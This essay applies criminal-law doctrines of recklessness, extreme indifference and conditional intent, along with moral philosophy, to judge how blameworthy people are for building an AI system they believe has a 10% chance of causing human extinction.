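The test fails here because the harm would also spoil what the marksman wanted. He would have held his fire for the sake of the bet alone, so we can't infer from his restraint how much he cared about the girl. Human extinction would also spoil almost any builder's plans. One way to fix the test is to imagine that the person gets both the harm and the prize. The marksman would hit the ball and the girl's arm, and the builder would enjoy ten years of wealth and fame before the system killed everyone. Anyone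 who would take that deal is plainly indifferent to other people's lives.

The repaired test still clears too many people. Someone might refuse the deal if the deaths were certain but accept it if there were a 10% chance of the deaths. That person cares a little, but the test can't show whether they care anywhere near enough.

Puppe concludes instead that if lawyers hold the marksman to have acted with intent even though his hope was the reason he fired, they no longer require the attitude they condemn to have demonstrably influenced what he did. The attitude then accompanies the act without explaining it, which is what critics mean when they say that this part of the law punishes people for their character. This seems too pessimistic. The marksman's low regard for the girl did influence him, because a man who cared more about her arm would not have taken *that* chance of hitting it for the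 sake of a bet. The influence is easy to miss if we ask only what he would have done had he been certain to hit her arm.

### Working back from the risk to the weight

The second procedure starts from the risk the person actually took. Antill sets it out in the published version of his article, *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing*, adapting a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an accident-law case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that skipping a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

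In a negligence case, the court supplies all three figures and uses them to judge the conduct. Antill works backwards from the conduct, using the person's own estimate of the probability and their own reasons for acting to infer how much the loss can have mattered to them.

Call that weight *w*. Someone who believes there is a probability P of causing the loss will discount it accordingly, so in their deliberation it counts for P × *w*. Against this stands B, which is now whatever they gain by taking the risk. If P × *w* had been greater than B, they would not have acted. They did act, so P × *w* was at most B. Dividing both sides by P gives:

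*w* ≤ B/P

Antill gives the example of a nightclub owner who locks a fire exit to collect a few more entry fees. Antill says that such people literally "treat life as cheap". To use made-up numbers, suppose the locked door brings in an extra $500 and the owner believes there is a 1% chance that it will get people killed. Then he valued his customers' lives at no more than $50,000 altogether.

B has to be the gain over the next best option, which can be much smaller than the value of the whole project. Antill also mentions a police officer who uses a chokehold instead of calming a suspect down. The officer gains only a few minutes, because the slower method would also have ended in an arrest. Simons gives an even clearer example, adapted from one by the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein. A woman wants to burn down her house for the insurance while someone is asleep inside. She believes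 he has a 5% chance of dying, and she knows he will be gone in an hour, but she won't wait. She gets the insurance money either way, so B is one hour of her time. Dividing that hour by 5% shows that she gave the man's life no more weight than twenty hours of waiting.

The arsonist case also shows whom the certainty test misses. Suppose she valued his life at ten hours of waiting. Had she been sure that he would die, she would have waited the hour, so she would count as merely negligent under Frank's formula. But at a 5% risk, the danger to him is worth only half an hour to her, so she lights the match. In general, the certainty test identifies only people who give the loss a weight of B or less. At a 10% risk, everyone whose weight lies between B and ten times B would refrain if the loss were certain but would still take the risk.

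### An illustrative calculation for the builders

Suppose a builder believes, as all four do, that the system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, which is about 8.2 billion people. Suppose the builder also regards the benefit of going ahead as equal to saving 10 million lives. All figures in this and the following calculations are illustrative.

The builder accepted a 10% chance that all 8.2 billion people would die for a gain of 10 million lives. The builder therefore gave those deaths no more weight than 100 million deaths deserve (10 million divided by 10%), or about 1.2% of the full loss. Someone who counted every life equally would have weighed an expected loss of 820 million lives against that gain.

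Even this ceiling may be too high, because the benefit is uncertain too. In the theory of culpability that Simons reviews in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010), Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan compare the risks a person believes they are imposing with the interests they hope to advance, discounted by the probability of advancing them. If the builder thinks the system has only an even chance of delivering its benefits, the ceiling falls to 50 million lives.

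Running a given risk for a given benefit puts the same upper limit on how much a person cared about humanity's survival, whether or not the risk worried them. Smaller choices can still distinguish a worried builder from an indifferent one, which matters for fairness to someone who has spent years on safety. Suppose that a month's delay would cut the danger by one percentage point, and that both builders value a month's lead as much as 100,000 lives. The indifferent builder refuses the delay, and so gives everyone's survival a weight of at most 10 million lives, about 0.12% of the lives that would be lost. The worried builder accepts the delay, which sets a lower limit of 10 million on the weight they give survival. Refusing a precaution can therefore reveal more than the decision to build, especially if the precaution required little sacrifice.

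### "Others would build it anyway"

All of this assumes that the builder's decision adds the whole 10%. Builders often deny that. They may say rivals would create almost the same danger without them, so the risk is 9.9% if they stay out and 10% if they join.

On that belief, P is only 0.1 percentage points. Dividing 10 million lives by 0.1% gives a ceiling of 10 billion, more than the number of people alive. Someone who gave every life its full weight could make this choice, because it adds an expected loss of 8.2 million lives for a gain worth 10 million. The expected loss would equal the gain if P were about 0.12 percentage points. If the builder believes that joining in makes the world safer, say because the rivals are more careless, the choice sets no ceiling.

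So one belief about what rivals would do can raise the ceiling a hundredfold. To work out how much someone cared, we should measure their marginal contribution, which is the danger their choice adds. People who care about others' lives want them to actually be safer, and staying out of a race that goes on regardless may do little for anyone's safety. A surgeon who takes on dangerous operations that a worse surgeon would otherwise perform isn't showing contempt for the patients.

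The excuse that someone else would have done the same is a much weaker answer to the charge of having caused the deaths. *The result and its causal explanation in Criminal Law* retells an example by the German jurist Karl Engisch, in which a murder victim's father attends the murderer's execution, pushes the executioner aside and presses the button himself. The executioner would have pressed it at the same moment, and the murderer would have died in the same way, yet it seems obvious that the father killed him. Similarly, a builder whose system killed everyone could not deny having killed them by pointing out that a competitor's system was nearly ready.

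The excuse also tends to mistakenly count only the risk a company adds while crediting it with all of AI's benefits. If rivals would build much the same system anyway, most of its benefits, including any cures it finds, would arrive without this company. The company may only bring them a few weeks sooner. If the marginal benefit shrinks a hundredfold, from 10 million lives to 100,000, along with the marginal risk, the ceiling drops back to 100 million.

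Some benefits, such as profits and fame, do depend on who builds the system. But a builder who uses these to justify a high B has to say that they value their own profits and fame as much as 10 million lives, which is a poor defence against a charge of indifference.

The belief about rivals is also relevant only if it affected the builder's decision. If the builder would have gone ahead at the full 10% risk without any rivals, then the rivals are no more relevant than a hope that had no effect on the decision.

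### Many small contributions

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument against judging acts only by the difference each one makes. In his simplest case, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, so judging their acts only by that difference would imply that neither harmed him, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

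In another of his cases, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small for any victim to notice. When all of them have pressed their buttons, the victims are in agony. Each torturer can truthfully say that no one feels any worse because of him.

Sometimes people's marginal contributions do add up to the whole risk. Simons discusses an example of Alexander and Ferzan's in which twenty people each fire at a victim to get into a gang, knowing that only one of the rifles is loaded but not which. Each shooter adds a 5% chance of killing the victim, so judging them one by one still accounts for all the danger. In Parfit's case of the two bullets, by contrast, the marginal contributions add up to zero even though a man is dead. The more readily other companies would fill the gap if one dropped out of a race to build AI, the more closely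 the race resembles Parfit's case.

Suppose five companies are racing. Each believes that the risk of extinction is 10% if all five build, 9.9% if it alone drops out, and zero if all five stop. Each expects a benefit worth 10 million lives from taking part. Each company's ceiling is then 10 billion lives, so its choice is compatible with full concern for everyone. Together, however, the five are running a 10% risk for benefits worth at most 50 million lives. If a single company had made that decision, its ceiling would be 500 million lives, about 6% of the loss. By this reasoning, five companies that care about humanity can act as a group the way one nearly indifferent company would.

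We can't fairly infer from this that each of the five is indifferent. Parfit's argument is mainly about whether they act wrongly, and people can take part in a collective wrong while caring a good deal about its victims. But the reasoning that excuses them also gives them a strong reason to want the race to end. If only its rivals keep a company from stopping, it can offer to stop on condition that they do too.

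Suppose a company would lose nothing by making such an offer unless the others accepted, and that they would then keep their word. If they accept, the company gives up a benefit worth 10 million lives and removes a 10% risk of extinction. A company that won't make the offer prefers keeping the benefit to removing the whole risk, so its ceiling is again 100 million lives. This holds however unlikely the others are to accept, because a smaller chance of agreement reduces the expected sacrifice and the expected gain in safety by the same proportion. Real offers do have downsides, and a company might reasonably fear that its rivals would cheat. Still, a company's claim that "others would build it anyway" is much more believable if it has tried to get the others to stop.

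### Why a high ceiling proves so little

The calculation gives only an upper bound on the weight a person places on the deaths. An upper bound of 10 billion lives is compatible with full concern or none, since a person who cares about nobody can happen to take a risk that a caring person would also take. The intender who builds at a 10% risk for 10 million lives' worth of other benefits has the same upper bound, 100 million lives, as anyone else who does so, even though the intender counts the deaths as a gain and so gives them negative weight. The calculation can therefore be good evidence of indifference, but it can't rule it out.

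The ceiling also depends on what the person believes, so wishful thinking can make someone look less indifferent. A builder who has decided that the chance of disaster is one in a million gets a ceiling of 10 trillion lives. Another of Simons's arsonists switches off the video feed that would have shown her that the person in the house will very likely die, because she doesn't want to know. Her low estimate of the risk results from how little she cares. One could instead use the probability she would have arrived at if she had looked properly, but then the calculation no longer describes her actual deliberation, and it raises Duff's question of what someone mindful of the victim would have believed. Beliefs about what rivals will do call for the same suspicion, since they are just as convenient and even harder to check.

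Not everyone weighs risks the way the derivation assumes, either. Some people treat a 10% chance as zero. Others act against their own judgement, a possibility that Antill sets aside. Their choices may reflect poor reasoning about probability or a weak will more than a low regard for life. These explanations are less plausible for a company whose business is calculating risks and which has years to think about this one.

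The hardest problem is deciding whose benefits count. Antill measures B by how much the goal matters to the person pursuing it. He stresses that B serves only to infer the value they put on the loss, and that a strong reason for acting doesn't make the act any less wrong. But this measure can make a vain person look concerned about others. If one builder wants to cure diseases and another wants to be remembered for ever, and each regards the goal as worth 10 million lives, they get the same ceiling. Because the calculation compares other people's lives with the builder's goal, a builder who craves glory enough can value lives far less than glory without getting a low ceiling. For judging blame, it seems better to enter the benefit at what it is really worth. A chance of lasting fame would then count for very little, and the second builder's ceiling would be much lower.

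Simons doubts that any such scale can measure culpability. He imagines a torturer who beats his victim for pleasure and plans to keep him alive to prolong it, but the victim dies. The torturer did not value his victim's life especially little compared with many murderers, yet he is among the worst of them because of his goal. Simons thinks culpability also depends on factors such as the alternatives reasonably available and the person's social role. He adds that many people who think punishment should match desert will reject grading people by how far they fall short on a scale. This is a good reason not to treat 1.2% as a measure of a builder's guilt. It is a much weaker defense for a builder who sought ordinary profit and turned down a cheaper way to lower the risk.

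## How criminal law grades extreme indifference

In some murder trials, jurors must decide whether a person who killed without meaning to is as blameworthy as one who meant to. Simons doubts that any scale can answer that question. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless killing is normally only manslaughter, but section 210.2(1)(b) makes it murder if the killer acted "under circumstances manifesting extreme indifference to the value of human life". Scottish and German courts reach similar results under different rules. English law has no such category, and murder there requires an intention to kill or seriously injure.

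No court has applied any of these rules to a risk of human extinction, so they bear on the four builders only by analogy. Murder is an awkward comparison because the charge requires a death, and after an extinction nobody would be left to bring it. Endangerment may be a closer match because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt, and in New York its most serious form has the same indifference requirement as murder.

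### Killing without meaning to

According to the Code's official commentary, which Simons quotes, purpose and knowledge matter in murder because a purposeful or knowing killing normally demonstrates "precisely such indifference to the value of human life". On this reasoning, an intended killing is so serious because of the indifference it shows, and a reckless killer who shows as much indifference has the same fault. This is hard to reconcile with Kagan's explanation in *Borden* of how mental states are ranked, according to which insufficient concern is always less culpable than a deliberate choice to do harm. Simons rejects the commentary's reasoning because he thinks aiming at a death is a different kind of fault from caring too little about one.

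The Code does not define "extreme indifference", but it presumes that people show it if they kill while committing certain serious felonies. The idea is much older. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, considered it murder to fire a gun coolly into a crowd and kill someone.

A leading American example is *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania. James Malone, aged 17, suggested to his friend William Long, aged 13, that they play "Russian poker", a version of Russian roulette. Long told him to go ahead. Malone held a revolver loaded with one cartridge against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull fired the gun, and Long died two days later. Malone said he had never meant to harm his friend. The jury believed him but still convicted him of second-degree murder, and the court upheld the conviction and his sentence of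 five to ten years.

The court wrote that the fatal consequences were "at least sixty per cent certain". With one cartridge in five chambers and no spin between pulls, three pulls of the trigger have a 60 per cent chance of firing it. But Malone testified that he had put the cartridge in the chamber next to the firing pin and did not expect the gun to go off. If that was true, he thought the risk was close to zero. The court relied on what he ought to have anticipated, but under the Code he would not even have been reckless unless he realised that he might have got the chamber wrong.

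The builders believe there is a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, so by their estimate each person alive faces half the risk of a single trigger pull on Malone's revolver. The lower risk doesn't settle much, because the Code sets no minimum probability for extreme indifference. The court also stressed that Malone's act was "uncalled-for". He had nothing to gain except a moment's excitement, whereas a builder will claim to be working towards cures or prosperity, and a jury would have to decide how much of that claim to accept.

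Malone's lawyer also argued that the death was an accident. The court agreed that Malone hadn't intended the death, but said he had pulled the trigger deliberately. A builder who deliberately released a dangerous system could also call the resulting deaths accidental, but the release would still have been deliberate.

### New York changes its mind

Courts have disagreed about whether extreme indifference describes the killer's state of mind or the killer's conduct. New York courts have taken both views of the phrase "depraved indifference to human life" in the state's statutes.

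In *People v. Register* (1983), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, took the second view by four votes to three. After a night of drinking, a man shot and killed someone in a bar for no apparent reason and seriously injured two others. He wanted the jury to consider whether he had been too drunk to have a depraved mind. The court held that depraved indifference described the objective circumstances of the killing, not a mental state, and that the only mental state prosecutors had to prove was recklessness.

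After that, prosecutors increasingly charged depraved indifference murder alongside intentional murder, which let them still win a murder conviction if the jury doubted the intent. In 2003 the court began to reverse convictions for depraved indifference murder. In one case the killer had shot his victim ten times, and the court held that the evidence pointed only to an intentional killing. Someone who wants his victim dead is not indifferent to whether the victim dies. In New York, then, a killer cannot both intend a death and be indifferent to it, while the Code's commentary treats intent as the clearest proof of indifference. The two positions are compatible if New York uses "indifferent" to mean having no preference about whether the victim dies and the commentary uses it to mean giving life too little weight.

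Judge Smith's majority opinion in *People v Feingold* (2006) overruled *Register*. Larry Feingold, an administrative law judge, tried to kill himself in his twelfth-floor Manhattan apartment. He taped up the door, turned on the gas, took tranquillisers and fell asleep in front of the oven. Hours later a spark, apparently from the refrigerator, set off an explosion that wrecked his walls and badly damaged neighbouring apartments. He survived, and nobody else was seriously hurt.

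The trial judge found that Feingold had been extremely reckless because he was absorbed in his own troubles, not because he had no regard for other people's lives. The judge convicted him of first-degree reckless endangerment anyway, believing that *Register* required it. The Court of Appeals reduced the conviction to the second degree. It held that depraved indifference is a mental state, and that putting many people in danger does not prove it.

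Judge Carmen Ciparick dissented. She thought that failing to think of the neighbours at all could itself be depraved indifference, much as Duff thinks a bridegroom who forgets his wedding shows that he doesn't care about the bride. The majority's ruling was narrower than it looks, because they accepted that another judge or jury might have inferred depraved indifference from the same facts. They also agreed that someone who derailed a train to kill himself, and so killed passengers in other cars, would be a "quintessential" case. Feingold's trial judge, however, had explicitly found in his favour on this point. His despair also makes that finding easier to accept than it would be for a founder who was absorbed in a product launch.

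The worried risk-taker and the indifferent builder build the same system with the same risk, so they would be hard to tell apart under *Register*. After *Feingold*, a New York court would have to consider whether each of them cared if people died.

### Swerving, and other things courts weigh

Courts can hardly ever observe indifference directly, so they look at what the person did about the danger. Judge Rivera's opinion in *People v Maldonado* (2014) describes a man who stole a minivan and fled from the police through a busy part of Brooklyn. He ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic and narrowly missed one pedestrian before he hit and killed another. A jury convicted him of depraved indifference murder, and his overall sentence was 20 years to life.

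The Court of Appeals reduced this to manslaughter, mainly because he had repeatedly swerved to avoid people and cars. A depravedly indifferent person, the court wrote, "does not care how the risk turns out". It contrasted him with three drunk drivers whose murder convictions it had upheld the year before. One had driven the wrong way along a highway for more than two miles and appeared to follow the headlights of oncoming cars as their drivers tried to avoid him. The court had reduced a similar conviction in *People v Prindle* (2011), also after a police chase.

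Swerving is weak evidence of concern, though, because a crash would have ended Maldonado's escape and might have killed him. The prosecution made a similar point about the end of the chase, when he drove into a parked car. He said he did it to avoid hurting anyone else, but other cars were blocking his way. The court saw no sign that escape was his only motive and gave him the benefit of the doubt. A builder's precautions can be just as ambiguous. Customers won't pay for a system that keeps crashing or insulting them, so a company would do some safety work even if it cared about nobody. Safety work that costs the company something and brings it no commercial benefit is much better evidence of concern.

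Simons lists the considerations that courts should weigh in deciding whether a reckless killing is bad enough to be murder, and says that they often do:

- whether the person intended to expose someone to the risk, as in Russian roulette
- whether they had an especially bad motive, such as sadism or financial gain
- whether anger, racism or another culpable emotion contributed to what they did
- whether the risk came from an immoral or illegal activity they had chosen to take part in
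- whether they created several risks in a short time
- whether they tried to avoid or reduce the risk, which counts in their favour

The indifferent builder would do better on this list than one might expect. He doesn't want to endanger anyone, isn't angry with anyone and, in most places, is breaking no law. Financial gain may count against him, though if courts took it to include ordinary profit, it would count against most businesses. A series of releases, each more dangerous than the last and following it within months, might also count against him. He clearly lacks the mitigating factor, which the worried risk-taker has, so the worried risk-taker would have the stronger case for a manslaughter verdict.

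### Wicked recklessness

Scots law traditionally defines murder as killing with either intent to kill or "wicked recklessness", which must be bad enough to suggest a depraved disregard for the consequences. According to the Scottish Law Commission, which recommends law reforms, lawyers usually understand wicked recklessness as not caring whether the victim lives or dies. Both kinds of murder carry a mandatory life sentence.

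Scots lawyers have not been sure that a wickedly reckless killer is as bad as a deliberate one. Chalmers (2018), in *The mens rea of murder*, notes that a standard textbook called their states of mind equally wicked and depraved, but that a Scottish court doubted this in 1996.

The definition's wording would cover a builder who doesn't care whether anyone survives, but in *HM Advocate v Purcell* (2007), a dangerous driving case, three judges ruled that wicked recklessness also requires an intention to injure. The Law Society of Scotland's *Wicked no more* (2025) reports criticism that this requirement excludes some killings that deserve to count as murder. *Reforming Wicked Recklessness in the Scottish Crime of Murder* likewise argues that the law can no longer deal adequately with deaths from extreme risk-taking where there was no assault.

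The Scottish Law Commission's *Report on the Mental Element in Homicide* (2025) proposes a compromise in which murder would require either an intention to kill, or an assault combined with "utter disregard" for whether the victim or anyone else lives or dies. An assault does not require a wish to injure, because the appeal decision in *Kirkup v HM Advocate* (2025) held that deliberate interference with another person is enough. So a man who only meant to frighten his victim could be guilty of murder. The lesser crime of culpable homicide would cover someone who endangered others with utter disregard for the consequences but assaulted nobody, which describes the indifferent builder almost exactly.

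### Duff's two drivers

Duff defends a restriction of this kind, although he also argues that practical indifference is the essence of recklessness. He thinks that killing someone through recklessness about their life is usually manslaughter, and is murder only if the killer was attacking the victim or meant to put them in danger.

Duff compares two drivers. Each speeds towards a pedestrian, realising that she might kill him but hoping he will get out of the way, and each hits and kills him. One is trying to frighten the pedestrian by endangering his life, and the other is just in a hurry. The drivers took the same risk with the same knowledge, yet Duff would convict the first of murder and the second of manslaughter. The first driver's purpose is to threaten the pedestrian's life, while for the second the danger is a side effect of getting somewhere quickly.

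Duff applies the same reasoning to two real cases. Pearl Hyam set fire to a house at night to frighten the woman who lived there, and two of the woman's children died. Duff thinks Hyam was a murderer because she meant to expose the people inside to a serious risk of death, even though she neither intended to kill nor was certain that anyone would die. In the other case, a robber and kidnapper carried a loaded gun to frighten people and left a young woman tied on a narrow ledge with a wire noose around her neck. He called the four resulting deaths accidents. Duff replies that a man who threatens people's lives to get what he wants makes himself fully responsible if they die.

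Duff's *Criminalizing Endangerment* gives a more general account of the difference. An attack shows hostility, because it fails if the victim comes to no harm. Culpable endangerment shows indifference. If nobody gets hurt, the person's plan hasn't failed, and they may even be relieved.

The indifferent builder resembles the driver in a hurry, because his project would go just as well if the people he endangers were perfectly safe. On Duff's view, his indifference, however extreme, could make him reckless and guilty of manslaughter, but not of murder. The verdict would change if he used the danger to get what he wanted. A builder who threatened to release an unsafe system unless a government paid him would be in the first driver's position, as would a state that built one to make its enemies afraid to attack.

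American law doesn't draw the line there. The drafters of New York's Penal Law gave the example of someone who opens the lions' cage at the zoo, who might only want to free the lions. Duff would presumably call any resulting death manslaughter, but in New York it could be murder.

Duff's restriction also may not identify the people who care least. The driver in a hurry refused to slow down for a few seconds, which would have kept the pedestrian safe. By the reasoning that applies to the arsonist who refused to wait an hour, she gave the pedestrian's life almost no weight. Duff could accept this, because his argument is about how closely a killer's aims connect her to the death, not how little she cared.

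### Conditional intent in Germany

German law comes closer than any of these to treating indifference as a form of intent. Under the doctrine of conditional intent, or *dolus eventualis*, a court can find that someone who knowingly risked a death acted intentionally. Conditional intent is enough for murder if the killing also has an aggravating feature, such as treachery or a base motive. Simons says the doctrine covers reckless people who "accept" the risk, and calls acceptance a notoriously vague criterion.

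German courts use a version of the consent theory. A person has conditional intent if they recognise that a death is a real possibility and approve of it, or at least reconcile themselves to it, for the sake of their goal. They are merely negligent if they seriously trust, rather than vaguely hope, that nobody will die.

"Approve" has a special legal meaning here. In a case decided in 1955 by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, two men wanted to rob an acquaintance and planned to choke him unconscious with a leather strap. Because this might kill him, they decided to hit him with a sandbag instead. When the sandbag burst, they used the strap after all, and he died. The court held that they had approved of his death in the legal sense, even though they would much rather he had lived.

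The rival indifference theory, which Karl Engisch proposed in 1930, would clear these robbers of intent, because they certainly found the death unwelcome. On his view, people act intentionally if they welcome a possible harm or don't mind it, and negligently if they find it unwelcome and hope to avoid it.

On Engisch's theory, the indifferent builder has conditional intent. Under a strict consent theory he might lack intent, because someone who has no attitude to a death hasn't approved of it, but German courts treat indifference to a recognised danger as a way of accepting it. The worried risk-taker is harder to classify. Engisch would call him negligent. A court might find that he had reconciled himself to the deaths, as the robbers did, or that a nine-in-ten chance of survival and years of safety work gave him serious grounds for trusting that nobody would die. German law can therefore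 distinguish the two builders, but it may also class both as intentional.

### The Berlin street race

The best-known recent case on conditional intent lasted six years. Shortly after midnight on 1 February 2016, two men raced along the Kurfürstendamm, one of Berlin's main shopping streets, and drove through several red lights. At the last crossing, one of them, driving at 160 km/h or more, hit a car that had a green light and killed its 69-year-old driver. A Berlin court convicted both racers of murder in 2017 and sentenced them to life in prison.

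The Federal Court of Justice overturned the verdict in 2018. The trial judges had found that the men accepted a possible death only as they entered the crossing, when they could no longer avoid the collision, and intent formed that late doesn't count. The trial judges also hadn't properly explained why men who were risking their own lives would not have trusted that things would end well.

At the retrial in 2019 a different panel of judges convicted both men of murder again. It found that the driver who hit the car had recognised the danger while he could still have braked, and that he thought running into the side of another car would not be very dangerous for himself. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice upheld his conviction but overturned the second driver's, because an agreement to race is not an agreement to kill and the second driver's guilt depended on his own state of mind. In 2021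 a Berlin court convicted the second driver of attempted murder and sentenced him to 13 years, which the Federal Court of Justice upheld in 2022. Late that year the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from the first driver, holding that the courts' concept of conditional intent was definite enough.

Several of these points carry over to builders. A builder who accepts the possibility of disaster only once a system is out of control has done so too late, because what matters is his attitude while he could still have held it back. Builders have months or years to form that attitude, while the drivers had seconds. The builder's own danger is evidence that he trusts in a good outcome, but it isn't conclusive, since people sometimes risk their lives for something they badly want to win. Companies don't share intentions just because they race each other. Each would have to answer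 for its own acceptance of the danger, and the second driver's case suggests that this might be true even if a competitor's system caused the deaths.

### How much parity there is

The law sometimes punishes an unintended killing less severely than an intended one even when it calls both murder. The US federal sentencing guidelines give first-degree murder, which includes premeditated killing, a base offence level of 43. Second-degree murder, which covers extremely reckless killings and intentional killings without premeditation, has a level of 38. Reckless manslaughter has a level of 18 and criminally negligent manslaughter 12. The table compares the federal system with three others, using the federal sentences recommended for someone with no criminal record.

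| System | Intended killing | Killing through extreme indifference | Ordinary reckless killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal guidelines | Life if premeditated | About 20 to 24 years | 27 to 33 months |
| Minnesota (maximum sentences) | 40 years, or life if premeditated | 25 years | 10 years |
| New York | Usually second-degree murder | Second-degree murder | Second-degree manslaughter |
| Scotland | Mandatory life | Mandatory life, if the killer intended to injure | Anything from an admonition to lifelong restriction |

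The figures for Minnesota come from Antill, whose main example of a callous killer is Derek Chauvin, the police officer who knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes. Chauvin's convictions included third-degree murder, Minnesota's version of killing through extreme indifference.

So New York and the Model Penal Code put the two kinds of killing in the same grade, while the federal guidelines and Minnesota grade premeditated killings higher. But even the federal guidelines treat extreme indifference much more like premeditation than like ordinary recklessness. A finding of extreme indifference raises the recommended sentence for a reckless killing almost ninefold. Because so much depends on that finding, the vagueness of the phrase is a serious problem and helps explain why courts like New York's have tried to keep the category small.

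### Crimes against whole groups

Genocide, the gravest international crime against groups, is a poor fit for indifference, though crimes against groups might seem a more natural comparison for the end of humanity than homicide, which deals with individual victims. The Genocide Convention of 1948 requires an "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, "as such". A builder who doesn't care whether such groups survive has no such intent. Even the intender might fall outside the definition, because he wants to get rid of all human beings and isn't singling out any group for what it is.

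The International Criminal Court's general rule is also strict. Unless a crime has its own standard, a person must either mean to cause a result or be aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, so awareness of a one-in-ten chance falls well short.

A proposed crime of ecocide would require a less culpable state of mind. In 2021 a panel of twelve lawyers, convened by the campaigning Stop Ecocide Foundation, drafted a definition for the International Criminal Court's statute. It covers unlawful or "wanton" acts committed with knowledge that they are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. "Wanton" means with reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the statute in 2024.

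This standard doesn't require anyone to intend the damage or be certain of it, so a builder who only foresaw a risk could in principle meet it. Prosecutors would still have to show that one in ten is a "substantial likelihood", and the builder could argue that the benefits justified the risk, as in any recklessness case. Prosecutors would also need damage to the environment, because the draft doesn't make human extinction a crime in itself.

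## Whether indifference can be as blameworthy as intent

Whether the law should grade extreme indifference alongside intent depends partly on whether aiming at a death is always morally worse than not caring about one. The four builders differ in whether they aim at humanity's end and whether they treat the deaths as a serious loss. The intender aims at the deaths and doesn't count them as a loss. The reluctant intender shares only the aim, the indifferent builder shares only the lack of concern, and the worried risk-taker has neither fault, at least not fully.

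Almost everyone would blame the intender most and the worried risk-taker least. Ranking the two in between is much harder, and so is judging how much less blame the indifferent builder deserves than the intender.

### Guided by evil

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, holds that it is worse to aim at a harm than to cause it as a foreseen side effect. The philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to explain why in his 1979 lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*.

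In Nagel's example, you twist a child's arm because hurting the child is the way to get help for your injured friends. Aiming at the pain means adjusting what you do to produce it, so if the child isn't hurt, you have to twist harder or try the other arm. When the child cries "Stop, it hurts!", the pain he gives as a reason to stop is your reason to go on. Evil should repel us, so Nagel describes a person who aims at it as "swimming head-on against the normative current". Someone who causes the same pain as a side effect doesn't adjust their actions to produce it, and would carry on as before if it stopped.

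Suppose an engineer finds a patch that would cut the chance that the builders' system kills everyone from 10% to 2%. Both intenders must see the patch as a setback, and if they are serious, they will look for a way to restore the danger. The worried risk-taker will be delighted. The indifferent builder will install the patch if it causes no inconvenience, but will leave it out if it would delay the launch by a week.

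Nagel raises an objection to his own argument. If you hurt the child only as a means, then arguably you are guided by the overall good, because you think helping your friends is worth the pain. The reluctant intender would say the same about a future without suffering. Nagel accepts that this looks right from outside, where a person chooses between states of the world as if taking a multiple-choice test. But people also act from their own point of view, and from there you are trying to cause pain. He calls the conflict a true dilemma with "no natural resolution". He explains why using evil as a means seems so awful to the person doing it, but he doesn't claim to have proved that this person's point of view should take priority.

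Nagel is also discussing what people may do, not how much to blame them. That isn't a serious obstacle, since Antill reports that far more philosophers accept a role for intention in judging blame than in judging permissibility. A bigger problem is that Nagel never compares the arm-twister with someone who doesn't care whether the child gets hurt. He says that deliberately letting another person twist the child's arm is open to the same kind of objection, and he contrasts this with failing to prevent it because you were busy with "something else which was more important". That is a decent excuse, but the indifferent builder doesn't have it, because a month's lead over a competitor isn't more important than everyone's lives.

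### Zero weight and negative weight

Another simple argument that intent is worse than indifference is arithmetical. Antill sets it out before criticising it. The fact that an act will harm someone is a reason against doing it, and this reason deserves some weight, R. A person who gives it a smaller weight, *r*, falls short of proper concern by R − *r*. A wholly indifferent person gives it no weight and falls short by R. A person who wants the harm counts it as a reason for acting, with weight W, and so falls short by R + W.

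If R is 100 and a malicious person gives the harm a weight W of 20 in its favour, he falls short by 120 and the indifferent person by 100. Since W is always more than zero, malice comes out worse than indifference to the same harm, although the difference may hardly matter if R is far larger than W.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka's account of virtue and vice has a similar structure. Hurka thinks that virtue is loving what is good and hating what is evil. A malicious person loves an evil, such as someone else's pain, while an indifferent person has no attitude to an evil that he ought to hate. Both are vices, but malice towards a given pain is worse, because the malicious person loves what he ought to hate. Hurka also thinks that a single act can be vicious whatever the person is usually like. In an example that Simons quotes, you see someone kick a dog for the pleasure of hurting it, and you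 call the kick vicious without first asking whether he makes a habit of it.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who write on moral psychology, likewise hold that people are to blame for an act to the extent that it manifests ill will or moral indifference. Both theories treat indifference as a ground for blame in its own right, so a builder couldn't escape blame for indifference by showing that he bore nobody any ill will.

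Alexander and Ferzan try to reduce every grade of culpability to a single fault, insufficient concern, which people show by taking risks that their reasons don't justify. As Simons explains it, knowledge is the extreme case of believing that a harm is likely, and purpose is the extreme case of having a bad reason for risking it. Alexander and Ferzan suggest that jurors ask whether the person's reasons were evil, antisocial, trivial, decent, or weighty enough to justify the act. On this view, the builder who intends the harm is the most culpable because his reason is the worst, and the intention itself adds no further blame.

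Antill points out that the R + W argument covers only people who value the harm itself. Someone who intends a harm as a means can still count it as a cost, even a very heavy one. The reluctant intender gives the deaths some positive weight *r* as a reason not to act, so he falls short by R − *r*, which is less than the indifferent builder's R. A contract killer who feels nothing about his victims might give their deaths no weight either way, and he would then fall short by R, the same as someone who is wholly indifferent.

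Antill adds that luck often determines whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Suppose the minds that the reluctant intender wants to create could live alongside humans, but the only system able to create them had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. If he went ahead with the same goal, regret and regard for people, he would be a risk-taker instead of an intender. If blame depends only on the weight he gives to human lives, this change in the facts can't make him less blameworthy.

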